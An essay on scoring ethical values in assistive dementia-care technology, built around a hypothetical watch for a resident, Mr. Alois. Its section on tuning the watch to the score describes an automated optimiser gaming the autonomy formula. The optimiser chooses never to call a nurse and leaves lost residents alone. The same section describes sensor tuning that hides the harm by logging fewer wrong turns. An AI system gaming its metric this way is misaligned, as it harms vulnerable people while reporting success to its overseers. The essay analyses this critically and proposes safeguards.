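### Help that people want

In *Between empowerment, patronization, and surveillance*, Löbe and Petersen (2025) report how people with dementia and family carers judged three devices: a GPS bracelet, a camera system that detects negative emotions, and a device that helps people dress. The interviewers presented the devices in short comic strips. All but two of the people with dementia were at an early stage.

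The 27 interviews come from the EIDEC project, and the value profiles appear to be based on them. *Social aspects of privacy in technologically assisted dementia care* also analyses 27 EIDEC interviews, so agreement among these publications would not be independent confirmation.

Some of the answers support using guided time. One carer said that without a GPS bracelet, a person with dementia might be unable to do anything without company. She clearly saw an escort as a loss of independence.

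The interviewers described two bracelets, one that reports its wearer's location continuously and another that sends a signal only when he leaves a set area. Many interviewees vehemently rejected permanent tracking, but if nobody comes to fetch the wearer, guided time is the same with both bracelets. A man with dementia expected that a wearer who kept going to a lake against instructions would face reproaches afterwards. That wearer still scores 100 per cent for autonomy because he walks alone.

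Other participants wanted less independence than the devices offered. Some people with dementia feared accidents or getting lost and would rather rely on others than be independent but alone. Participants with dementia also preferred human help with dressing, even if a device might let them do it alone. One said "a robot would be nothing for me", though he could imagine a carer seeing it as a gain. A family carer disagreed, thinking a man might take advice more readily from a clothes hanger than from his carer.

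Most participants were imagining devices they had never used, but their answers show that a minute with a nurse can mean different things to different people.

Löbe and Petersen examine empowerment, which includes making one's own decisions, taking part in social life and gaining control. They draw on care ethics, which emphasises people's dependence on one another, and hold that empowerment requires a supportive environment as well as autonomy. Philosophers such as Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar have developed relational accounts of autonomy itself, in which people form and carry out their own decisions partly through their relationships with others.

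Suppose Mr. Alois wants to visit a friend at the other end of the building and asks a nurse to take him. On a relational account of autonomy, her help can support his autonomy, because without it he couldn't do what he had decided to do. But the formula subtracts the whole walk from his score, and it gives him a perfect score if she refuses and he stays in his room.

Under relational accounts, help isn't always justified just because the person accepts it. Someone may accept an escort because refusing has never worked, or agree to tracking out of guilt towards an exhausted daughter. It matters whether the person could say no without losing care or goodwill.

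An assessor could therefore record whether the resident requested, accepted or resisted each episode of guiding, and count only the resisted minutes as violations. If Mr. Alois welcomed two of the three guided walks under strategy A and resisted the third, his violation score would fall from 20 to 6.7 per cent. Strategy B would have the same score if he resisted its one guided walk. But the nurse who guided him shouldn't be the only person to decide whether he welcomed it.

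### Assistive validity

Researchers often judge assistive technology by its technical performance or by whether people like it. In *From Technical Performance to Assistive Validity*, Giraldo and Sacchi (2026) reviewed 45 publications on evaluating assistive technology that uses AI and identified 16 approaches. Fifteen explicitly covered the person, for example through satisfaction or preferences, and nine covered the activities a device supports. Only two were designed to follow everyday outcomes over time, and only one explicitly assessed participation, meaning involvement in life situations.

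ECQ with value profiles was among the 16. Giraldo and Sacchi credit it with explicitly examining how well automated actions fit a person's values, but they found no independent external validation of it.

They propose "assistive validity" as a broader standard. It is the extent to which a system's performance gives a particular person, in a particular setting, support that is accessible, controllable, safe and meaningful. They set out five propositions:

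1. Good technical performance may be necessary, but it is not sufficient.
2. Assistive validity depends on the person and the context, so it isn't a fixed property of a device.
3. The system has to support goals, activities and participation that matter to the person.
4. Agency is part of assistive validity. It includes being able to understand, influence, correct, reject or interrupt what the system does.
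5. The strongest evidence comes from real use and, where relevant, from following it over time.

Accuracy alone doesn't show that the value was respected, because the harm an error does depends on how the system is used. A wrong film recommendation does little harm, but a wrong description of an obstacle may cause a fall.

Acceptance questionnaires have a different weakness, which is that they mostly predict whether people will adopt a device and provide little information about how much control people have while using it. For example, Mr. Alois might like his watch very much but be unable to stop it from calling a nurse.

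The term "assistive validity" may confuse readers because Jacobs and Wallach use "validity" to mean that a score measures what it should, while Giraldo and Sacchi use "assistive validity" to mean that a technology helps someone in a meaningful way. A valid autonomy score could therefore show that a watch has poor assistive validity. Giraldo and Sacchi propose assistive validity as a standard, but nobody can yet use it to score a watch.

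### Tuning the watch to the score

Using a score to choose a strategy can weaken the connection between the score and the value. Jacobs and Wallach describe American school districts that used students' test results to judge teachers and decide whether to keep them. Schools manipulated their scores, and teachers had a reason to "teach to the test" instead of offering a richer curriculum.

An engineer could produce a similar result without meaning to cheat by having a program search for the call threshold with the best autonomy score. The formula has a known loophole because it counts leaving a lost resident alone as respecting his autonomy. The table assumes three episodes an hour, prompts that take a minute each and work one time in five, and a nurse who arrives after one minute and guides the resident for four.

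| Call threshold | Average autonomy score | Average minutes lost and alone per episode | Longest possible time lost and alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 1.0 | 1 minute |
| 5 | 93% | 3.7 | 6 minutes |
| 10 | 98% | 4.6 | 11 minutes |
| 20 | 99.8% | 5.0 | 21 minutes |
| Never call | 100% | 5.0 | No limit |

The program would never call. Including the average time lost in the assessment would give only a weak warning, because most episodes end early and the average barely rises above a threshold of 10, even though the longest episodes get much worse.

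Tuning the sensors could hide the damage completely. If a watch detects fewer wrong turns, it calls nurses less often, which raises the autonomy score. It also logs fewer wrong turns, so residents appear safer.

One remedy is a held-out measure, which the designers check only after tuning. It should come from a different source, such as an observer who times how long residents are lost. If the autonomy score has improved but residents are lost for longer, the home should reject the new strategy. The held-out measure becomes less reliable if the designers keep adjusting the watch after each check, because they are then tuning to that measure too. The home should use the measure sparingly and replace it from time to time.

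Residents can also review the strategy that scores best. Staff could draw its longest episodes as comic strips, like those in Löbe and Petersen's study, where people with dementia formed clear opinions about devices they had not used. Mr. Alois may feel strongly about spending 21 minutes lost in the basement even if he has no opinion about a threshold of 20.

### A validation study in a real home

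Researchers can test whether guided time measures autonomy without a randomised trial. They only need residents whose guided time differs, as it does in the daily life of a home. Shore, Hwang and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating the Feasibility of Technology-Based Interventions in Disability and Rehabilitation*, explain why randomised trials are often a poor fit for this kind of technology. People may use a device for years in many settings, researchers can't easily hide who has it, and withholding useful help can be unethical.

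Shore and colleagues distinguish feasibility studies, which refine a technology and how people use it, from pilot studies, which try out a later outcome study on a small scale. The home could begin with a few residents to see whether they keep the watch on and whether observers can record guiding without getting in the way. Then 40 residents might each wear the watch for 30 observed hours, at a setting they or their representatives had agreed to. Researchers would compare guided time with other evidence.

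| Comparison measure | Expected result if guided time reflects autonomy |
|---|---|
| Residents' answers, with pictures, about whether they went where they wanted that day | Less guided time goes with more control |
| Ratings of residents' control by observers who don't know the scores | Less guided time goes with higher ratings |
| Walking speed and number of nurses on duty | Little connection |
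| Trips that residents choose for themselves in the following month | Less guided time goes with more trips |

Existing questionnaires could add to this. In IPPA, people name the everyday problems that matter most to them and later report whether these have become easier. Giraldo and Sacchi found evidence that IPPA is valid and detects change, but less evidence that it is reliable. QUEST 2.0 would be a poor main comparison because it measures satisfaction with a device rather than autonomy, and it has a marked ceiling effect, with too many people scoring near the top for it to separate them well.

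The researchers should say in advance what would count against the score. Suppose they expect a correlation of 0.7 between unguided time and residents' answers, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no connection. If they find 0.3 among 40 residents, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.01 to 0.56. This is strong evidence against 0.7 but doesn't rule out zero. The researchers can therefore refute an ambitious claim for the score with data from one home, but they would need several homes to confirm a modest one.

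The score would also be less credible if guided time correlated more strongly with walking speed than with residents' answers, or if residents who had welcomed a nurse's arm felt more in control than those who had received no help.

A flaw in the comparison measure could also cause a poor match. The researchers should ask some residents the same questions twice on the same day to see whether their answers stay the same. For residents who can't answer, observers could record signs such as pulling away or setting off eagerly. Relatives' guesses would be a weak substitute because carers often misjudge what people with dementia value.

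If the score matches the other evidence better when it counts only the guiding that residents resisted, the home should consider changing the formula. But the researchers would have to test the new formula on different residents, because choosing the best of several formulas on one set of data is another form of tuning.

### Who should design the measure?

Data can't settle whether a welcome arm should count against autonomy. *Democratising Measurement* (Alexandrova and Fabian, 2022) discusses this problem for "thick" concepts, which describe and evaluate at the same time. Its main example is well-being, but autonomy is also a thick concept. To say that staff respected Mr. Alois's autonomy is to report what they did and to approve of it.

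Alexandrova and Fabian see three ways to measure such a concept. Researchers can turn it into a technical term, for instance by calling the score "unguided time" and dropping any claim about autonomy. They can make the value judgement themselves and defend it. Or they can settle it through a legitimate process that includes the people whose lives the measure may affect. Alexandrova and Fabian accept the first two in some research, but favour the third when the results will guide policy or services, as a score that decides when a nurse comes would.

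Their method, co-production, draws on different kinds of expertise. Members of the public know what living with the problem is like, researchers know the theories and statistics, and service providers know what works day to day. For the watch, residents could say whether welcome help counts as a violation, researchers could calculate how many hours to record, and nurses could point out that nobody can press a button while supporting an unsteady man with both hands.

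Alexandrova and Fabian tried this with Turn2us, a British anti-poverty charity that wanted to measure "thriving". They surveyed 1,550 of its users and set up a working group of charity staff, academics and people who had experienced financial hardship. The members conducted 23 interviews with one another and agreed on a theory of thriving. Another 12 people who had experienced hardship then reviewed the theory and mostly suggested changes to its wording. The project used grant money to pay its co-production partners for their time.

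The group had not produced a fully validated scale when Alexandrova and Fabian wrote about it. Their case shows that such a group can agree on a definition, but it does not yet show that the resulting measure works. People with dementia would also need shorter meetings, more pictures and more reminders than this process allowed.

*We should not align quantitative measures with stakeholder values* takes the opposite position in its title. It counts a design choice in a measure as value-laden only if the evidence doesn't settle it and it has morally significant consequences. On that definition, leaving out welcome help is a value-laden choice, but recording guided time in minutes rather than seconds is not. One practical reason for caution is that nobody can compare watches across homes if every home designs its own autonomy score. A confident majority of residents might also define autonomy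 in a way that overlooks someone who rarely speaks up.

Alexandrova and Fabian concede that participation can become a formality and that shared design may require technical compromises. They reply that the usual procedure has drawbacks too, since specialists sometimes discard a question for having the wrong statistical properties even though patients consider it crucial.

It seems best to give residents a large say in what the score should mean, and also to test whether it measures that. For example, they might all agree that only unwelcome help violates autonomy. But if observers can't tell a resident who welcomes a nurse's arm from one who has given up objecting, the formula needs more work, even if many people helped write it.

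## Does measuring compliance reduce ethics to calculation?

Better evidence for the autonomy score wouldn't satisfy a critic who objects to scoring autonomy at all. The usual complaint is that ECQ reduces ethics to calculation, but critics may have any of three claims in mind:

- Scores can inform ethical judgement. A care home that knows how long Mr. Alois is lost under each call threshold can choose better than one that guesses.
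- Scores can replace ethical judgement. The home uses whichever threshold scores best, and nobody has to think about it further.
- Being ethical just is scoring well. Once the watch has a perfect score, it makes no sense to ask whether it treats Mr. Alois badly.

People can hold one of these views without the others. A manager might let scores replace judgement because the staff are busy and the scores are usually right, without believing that ethics is only a matter of scores.

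Schicktanz and colleagues claim only that scores can inform judgement. They describe ethical reflection as a process in which people recognise a problem, gather facts, compare theories, test whether a rule fits the case, justify a decision and make the whole procedure socially legitimate. They say no fixed set of values can replace this process. In an earlier version of their article, they reserve the term "ethical machine" for a machine that could revise its norms, understand the alternatives, discuss the arguments for changing them and justify the result.

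In the EIDEC final report, Schicktanz and colleagues write that in various ethical systems, only a sentient agent can act ethically. They did not expect computers to become sentient in the foreseeable future, so they advise care with terminology. By that standard, an assistive watch with perfect scores complies with a list of values without being ethical.

Shaukat and colleagues are less careful when they present ECQ as a way "to ensure the ethicality of a technology". This wording suggests that a good score is enough to show a technology is ethical. It is probably just loose, since they call their own definitions oversimplified in the same paper, but a manufacturer could still quote it to advertise a product as ethical.

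### Bentham's sum

The philosopher Jeremy Bentham made the classic attempt to calculate what is right in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). He listed seven features that matter in a pleasure or pain: how intense it is, how long it lasts, how certain it is, how soon it comes, how likely it is to bring more of the same, how unlikely it is to bring the opposite, and how many people it affects. To judge an act, one subtracts each person's total pains from their total pleasures, then adds up the results.

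Under strategy A, Mr. Alois spends 12 minutes of the hour being led and 3 minutes lost and alone, compared with 4 minutes being led and 10 minutes lost and alone under strategy B. Suppose being led annoys him at an intensity of 2 and being lost frightens him at an intensity of 3. Strategy A then causes 12 × 2 + 3 × 3 = 33 units of pain and B causes 4 × 2 + 10 × 3 = 38, so A is better for him, though including the nurse and the other residents could change the result.

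Bentham's calculation is a weighted sum, but its weights are facts about how Mr. Alois feels. Bentham held that only pleasure is good in itself and only pain is bad in itself, so the total determines which act is right. That is a version of the claim that being ethical consists in scoring well. He wanted people to keep the calculation in view, and thought their judgements would be more exact the closer their reasoning came to it, but he didn't expect them to work through it before every moral judgement.

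ECQ is much less ambitious than Bentham's calculus. It scores each value separately, doesn't reduce values to pleasure and doesn't add up different people's welfare. Many standard objections to Bentham, such as the complaint that a large total can hide one person's misery, therefore don't apply to it. But Bentham had no instrument for measuring intensity, whereas the Rostock researchers chose quantities that a program can time. Anyone can reproduce their numbers, although these measure something other than what Bentham thought mattered.

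### Judgement without a rulebook

The philosopher John McDowell argued in "Virtue and Reason" (1979) that nobody can write down everything a good person knows about how to act. He took the idea from Aristotle, who thought general statements about conduct hold only for the most part. On McDowell's account, a kind person is reliably sensitive to what each situation requires. However carefully she tried to turn this sensitivity into a code, she would eventually meet cases where applying the code mechanically struck her as wrong.

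McDowell argues that acting consistently doesn't prove that a kind person is following a rule, even one she can't state. He uses an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein, in which a pupil learns to continue a series by adding 2. The instruction and the examples so far don't by themselves determine the next step, because someone could always interpret them differently. We continue in the same way because we share a sense of what counts as the same. If consistency in arithmetic depends on this shared sense, consistency in kindness may too, so an engineer can't assume that finishing the code would capture what the kind person does.

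A nurse who knows Mr. Alois might let him wander on an ordinary afternoon but go to him at once on the anniversary of his wife's death. The designers could add a rule for anniversaries, but they would then need more rules for the day after a bad night and for the song that always upsets him.

McDowell's argument concerns rules that people can state. A program trained on many judged cases doesn't need them, so the argument doesn't show that such a program must fail. ECQ can't be defended in this way, because its main attraction is that anyone can read and criticise its formulas.

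Engineers have found virtue hard to codify. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (2024) reviews work on ethical programs that use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. It lists 12 works based mainly on duties and four based on virtue ethics, and attributes the difference to the difficulty of codifying virtue. That fits McDowell's view, although a shortage of attempts is weak evidence that virtue can't be codified.

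### Attention to one person

Care ethicists begin with relationships in which one person depends on another. The political theorist Joan Tronto describes four elements of good care: noticing a need, taking responsibility for it, meeting it competently and paying attention to how the person responds. A caregiver can get a resident to every appointment on time and still fail to notice what the resident needs or how they respond to the care.

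The ethicist Aimee van Wynsberghe applied Tronto's elements to care robots in 2013. She examined lifting, during which the patient is vulnerable and contact with the nurse helps build trust. A robot that lifts patients by itself removes the nurse from the lift. A powered suit reduces the strain on the nurse's back but keeps her with the patient. The two designs might score equally well on a count of safe lifts.

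Schicktanz and colleagues cite van Wynsberghe as an advocate of building values into care robots during development, but her work counts against assuming that a value requires the same thing in every practice. The ECQ formula for guided time rests on this assumption, since it treats a walk to lunch and a walk to a frightening medical examination alike.

Boddington (2025), in *Dementia care*, gives evidence of what can happen when people record behaviour without understanding it. The chapter draws on more than 500 days of observation over eight years on acute hospital wards in England and Wales. In a typical case, a patient with dementia tries to get out of bed to go to the toilet. A nurse explains there is no need, because the patient is wearing a continence pad. The patient keeps trying, so staff raise the bed rails, and the patient climbs over them and is more likely to fall. This was so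 common that the researchers called these patients "climbers".

Staff took the patient's climbing as a sign of irrationality, although the patient may have been determined to use the toilet. Boddington points out that behaviour is more than bodily movement and that people need understanding to interpret it correctly. A classification can also produce its own evidence, because the patient resists the resulting treatment and the resistance appears to confirm the label.

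The same could happen with Mr. Alois's watch. Suppose that on the way to his appointment he leaves the route for six minutes to look at the garden and ignores two prompts. The log shows him as disoriented and unguided for 10 per cent of the hour. If a nurse fetches him sooner next time, his safety score improves, and if he protests, the staff may conclude that he is getting more confused.

Replacing sensors with human judges would not rule out mistakes, since the staff who misread the climbers were standing at the bedside. Boddington notes that human oversight of a machine may not solve the problem because people read the same behaviour differently. Her evidence favours slow, curious observation over quick classification, whether by people or machines. A log could even help, if a nurse noticed from it that he stops at the same window every day and asked him why.

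Her observations also raise a problem for the modest claim that scores inform judgement. On the wards, staff prioritised what they could easily measure over many other concerns in care. They had to record falls, for example, and they tried to prevent wandering because they feared falls. The observers found no malpractice, and staff can have these priorities without believing that fall statistics can replace judgement. If a care home introduced ECQ purely for information, its staff could likewise come to focus on minutes lost and overlook loneliness.

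Shaukat and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem when they write that quantifying values relies heavily on isolating them, standardising them and taking them out of context. They value the objectivity and reliability this brings, but ask for critical awareness of what it leaves out. Awareness is a weak safeguard when staff are busy, and a regular meeting at which a nurse who knows Mr. Alois goes through his worst-scoring episodes would be a stronger one.

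### Benchmarks and moral facts

A benchmark is a set of test cases and a way of scoring performance on them. LaCroix and Luccioni (2025) argue in *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics* that nobody can build a benchmark for how ethical an AI system is.

LaCroix and Luccioni start from the fact that a benchmark needs correct answers. A test of image recognition has them because a picture either shows a horse or doesn't. A test of "ethicality" would need moral facts, and its designers would need a way of knowing them. Moral realists believe that such facts exist, independent of what anyone thinks. Emotivists hold that moral claims express feelings, and error theorists hold that all moral claims are false. LaCroix and Luccioni don't try to settle this dispute, but they object that designers of ethics benchmarks assume realism without defending it.

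Their main example is the Moral Machine, an online game in which people choose whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. A car that matched the players' answers would agree with public opinion, which may be wrong. Philosophers also design such dilemmas to bring out conflicts between moral theories, not to have a correct answer.

Their second argument doesn't depend on whether moral facts exist. Real life includes many rare situations, and a system may do the most harm in one that the test omitted. This applies to simulation. If a dangerous event happens in one run in 10,000, a set of 1,809 runs, the number in the later Rostock study, will miss it about 83 per cent of the time. If the simulator can't produce the event at all, no number of runs will reveal it.

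The point about rare situations seems stronger than the one about realism. Even if moral facts exist, the people who label the test cases may be mistaken about them, so a realist should be just as cautious about a score for "ethicality". LaCroix and Luccioni's alternative, which is to talk about values, isn't neutral either. They call values "unambiguously relative", but a realist might reply that some values are worth holding whether or not anyone holds them.

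Their practical advice to state which values a system serves, and whose values those are, still holds despite this objection. ECQ already requires a chosen list of values, so its users can follow the advice by naming who chose the list. A manufacturer could then truthfully say that a watch stayed within one care home's limits on guided time and time lost, but those scores couldn't justify calling it an "ethical watch".

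### Asking critics for a counterexample

Schicktanz and colleagues defend scoring because it forces people to state their assumptions. In a thought experiment, people can agree that the watch should respect autonomy without deciding whether a prompt on the wrist interferes with it, but anyone who writes a formula has to decide. They think it is also useful when people can't agree on a formula, because the disagreement exposes inconsistent or ambiguous moral opinions that have nothing to do with machines.

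They leave the final evaluation to people. For example, they discuss an eight-level scale of automation, from no automation to no human involvement. They say people can use a simulation to test and quantify these levels, but not to decide which level is morally better.

Their boldest argument answers anyone who says a value can't be quantified. The defender of ECQ offers a formula for the value and challenges the critic to show where it goes wrong.

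It is reasonable, up to a point, to ask critics for a case that the measure gets wrong. A critic who feels that something is missing can often describe one, and doing so helps everyone. For example, the lost man in the basement with a perfect autonomy score is a good counterexample to the first autonomy formula.

However, challenging the critic to find a counterexample also shifts the burden of proof. The critic says that no formula captures autonomy. Offering a formula refutes this only if the formula does capture autonomy, which its author hasn't yet shown. Failing to find a counterexample after a short search is weak evidence that none exists. If the critic does find one, it defeats only that formula, so the author can offer another and the critic has to start again.

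The burden of showing what a formula leaves out also falls heavily on the people least able to do it. Mr. Alois can pull his arm away from a nurse, but he may not be able to explain what the formula misses. It would be fairer to expect whoever proposes a formula to look for its failures and to include residents in the search.

Suppose the designers accept this duty and revise the autonomy formula to exclude any guiding that he accepted and could have refused without losing anyone's goodwill. The formula would be better, but applying it would require ethical judgement, because only someone who knows him and the staff can judge whether he was free to refuse. A sensor can measure only how long a nurse guides him.

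Repairing the safety definition depended on judgement in a different way. The researchers rejected their first version because its results contradicted common sense, for which they had no formula. Scores therefore cannot replace judgement, since someone has to recognise when a formula needs repair. They can still inform judgement, because people can learn from a formula that they are still correcting.

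Designers could partly test whether the repairs are improving the formula by trying each new version on cases that played no part in the repair. If failures became rarer and milder, the repairs would be making a meaningful improvement, even if the formula never became perfect. If each new batch of cases produced as many serious failures as the last, McDowell's view would seem right for that value. Schicktanz and colleagues describe only one repair in detail, which is not enough to show which pattern holds.

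### A reward for every policy

The EIDEC final report claims that every ethical theory has a policy and every policy has a reward function, which sounds much more like a reduction of ethics to calculation. Schicktanz and colleagues conclude from this claim that designers must build that policy or reward function into the assistive system.

We can easily turn any fixed policy into a reward function by giving the system a point whenever it does what the policy requires. This works even for a foolish or cruel policy, such as locking Mr. Alois in whenever the nurses are busy. The reward function doesn't help us discover the right policy, because we need to know what the policy requires before we can assign points.

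It also leaves out the reasons for acting. A nurse may stay with Mr. Alois because he is frightened, because she promised to, or because her manager is watching. If she does the same thing in each case, the same reward function fits all three.

The step from an ethical theory to a policy is harder. Many theories allow several acceptable actions in a situation, and they often distinguish between bad actions and terrible ones. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, studied whether reward functions can express requirements of this richer kind. A Markov reward depends only on the current situation, the action taken and perhaps the situation that follows, but not on earlier history. They considered three kinds of requirement:

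- a set of acceptable policies
- a partial ranking of policies, for example into great, good and bad
- a partial ranking of trajectories, which are sequences of situations and actions

"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" (Abel et al., 2021) considers three kinds of task: a set of acceptable behaviors, a partial ordering of behaviors, and a partial ordering of trajectories. It proves that each kind includes cases that no Markov reward captures. In one example, a robot on a grid may move in any direction, provided it always moves in the same one.

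Equal treatment in a nursing home can have the same structure. Suppose Mr. Alois gets lost, and then a neighbour gets lost in the same way. The home accepts a system that calls a nurse for both or prompts both, but not one that treats them differently. Let the system earn a reward of *a* for calling a nurse for Mr. Alois and *b* for prompting him, and *c* and *d* for doing the same for the neighbour.

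| Policy | Acceptable? | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Call for both | Yes | *a* + *c* |
| Prompt both | Yes | *b* + *d* |
| Call for Mr. Alois, prompt the neighbour | No | *a* + *d* |
| Prompt Mr. Alois, call for the neighbour | No | *b* + *c* |

The two acceptable totals add up to *a* + *b* + *c* + *d*, and so do the two unacceptable ones, so no choice of numbers can make both acceptable policies score higher than both unacceptable ones. If the two acceptable policies tie for the best score, the unacceptable ones tie with them.

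Abel and colleagues show that reward can't always single out even one acceptable policy, because it can't separate policies that differ only in situations that never arise. For example, two door systems might behave identically except that one would keep the doors locked in a fire. If no fire can occur in the model, both earn the same total reward, although a care home should accept only the one that would unlock them.

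Such cases also arose when Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies for small artificial environments, most with four situations and three actions. Under nearly every condition they tried, reward could not express some of the sets, and it could express fewer of them as the acceptable policies became more varied. They also proved that a requirement may have a suitable reward function in each of two environments but no single function that works in both. A manufacturer therefore can't assume that a reward designed for one nursing home will express the same requirement in another.

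Designers can sometimes work around the limit by adding information to the description of the situation. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) reports that a simple procedure of this kind resolves one of the counterexamples. If the description of the neighbour's situation includes what the system did for Mr. Alois, the system can lose points for treating the neighbour differently. But someone first has to realise that equal treatment matters.

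Using several rewards also helps. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, proved that, apart from degenerate cases, every set of deterministic policies has a multidimensional reward that characterises it. In the example of the two residents, two scores are enough: the number of calls for Mr. Alois minus the number for his neighbour, and the reverse. Neither score is negative only when the two numbers are equal.

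ECQ's separate scores are therefore a better basis for expressing ethical requirements than the project report's single reward function. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues for several objectives for a similar reason, to keep trade-offs between virtues explicit. According to *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026), several reward functions are also easier to interpret as different moral reasons. The paper adds that ranking the functions in a fixed order gives the reasons the same relative importance everywhere, whereas a nurse might put safety first near a staircase and privacy first near a bathroom.

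Computers may still be able to handle ethical requirements. For example, a very short program could check whether two residents got the same treatment. Abel and colleagues found limits on only one way of expressing requirements, but those limits are enough to undermine the inference from "every policy has a reward" to "every ethical theory is a reward to maximise".

### Rewriting duties as outcomes

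Moral philosophers have a similar debate about "consequentializing". Consequentialists hold that the right act is the one with the best outcome. To consequentialize a theory that seems incompatible with this view, such as one based on duties, philosophers rank outcomes by the factors that matter in that theory, so that choosing the act with the best outcome gives the same verdicts as the original theory.

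Schroeder (2017), in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, gives the example of an absolute ban on lying. The consequentializer restates it as roughly the view that each person should regard their own lies as infinitely bad. Without the words "their own", the theory would require a nurse to lie to Mr. Alois if this prevented two colleagues from lying to him.

A designer could likewise assign an infinite penalty to locking residents in. This works as long as the outcomes are certain. But if one door system has a one-in-ten chance of trapping Mr. Alois and another has a one-in-a-million chance, both have an infinitely bad expected result, so the penalty gives no reason to prefer the safer system.

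Portmore, in *Deontology Is Compatible with Act-Consequentialism*, argues that the two kinds of theory are closely connected, contrary to the textbook view that they exclude each other. One critic, Paul Hurley, disputes the common assumption that every plausible moral theory has a consequentialist counterpart. Another, Muñoz (2020), argues in *The Rejection of Consequentializing* that constructing such counterparts, or "consequentializing", undermines the appeal of consequentialism. That appeal comes from judging acts by their outcomes, which removes the distinction between killing and letting die. A consequentializer who restores the distinction by calling killing a worse outcome gives up the reason for looking at outcomes.

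The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three types of consequentializing and notes that many objections apply only to some of them. Muñoz's argument is a challenge to anyone who concludes from the translation that duties were always about outcomes, but it has little force against someone who uses the translation only to compare verdicts.

Other philosophers have proposed the reverse translation, which turns consequentialist theories into theories of duty with the same verdicts. If matching verdicts were enough to show that duties are really a matter of maximising, they would also show the opposite, that maximising is really a matter of duty.

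Schroeder concludes that the arguments for consequentializing do not significantly threaten a committed non-consequentialist, and that this has implications for fields such as economics and decision theory, which sometimes represent non-consequentialist theories in consequentialist form. The project report's remark about reward functions seems to describe this kind of representation. A programmer can represent "never lock a resident in" as a penalty to be minimised, but that doesn't mean the reason for the rule is to improve a score.

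### Certificates and automatic settings

Schicktanz and colleagues present ECQ mainly as a way to examine and discuss values. But people could also use it to certify a watch, as the phrase about ensuring ethicality suggests, or to choose a setting automatically, which is close to the researchers' eventual aim of finding the best strategy for a given value model. The objections affect some of these uses more than others.

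| Objection | Aid to discussion | Certificate | Automatic optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good judgement goes beyond stated rules | Weak, because people can overrule a score | Strong, because buyers may not see the cases where the rules fail | Strong, because nobody reviews the choice |
| Care requires attention to one person | Moderate, because scores can distract staff | Strong, because one certificate covers very different residents | Strong, unless staff can adjust the setting for each resident |
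| A score for "ethicality" assumes moral facts | Weak, if the values are named | Strong, if the label says "ethical" | Weak, if nobody calls the result ethical |
| One reward can't express every requirement | Weak, because the scores stay separate | Weak, for the same reason | Strong, if the program maximises a single reward |

A care home could use a program for only part of the choice. The program could discard the dominated call thresholds, which in Mr. Alois's hour would leave 0 and 2, and he and the staff could choose between those. They should still look at the discarded thresholds, because one may be better in a way nobody scored, such as giving him time at the garden window before anyone comes to fetch him.
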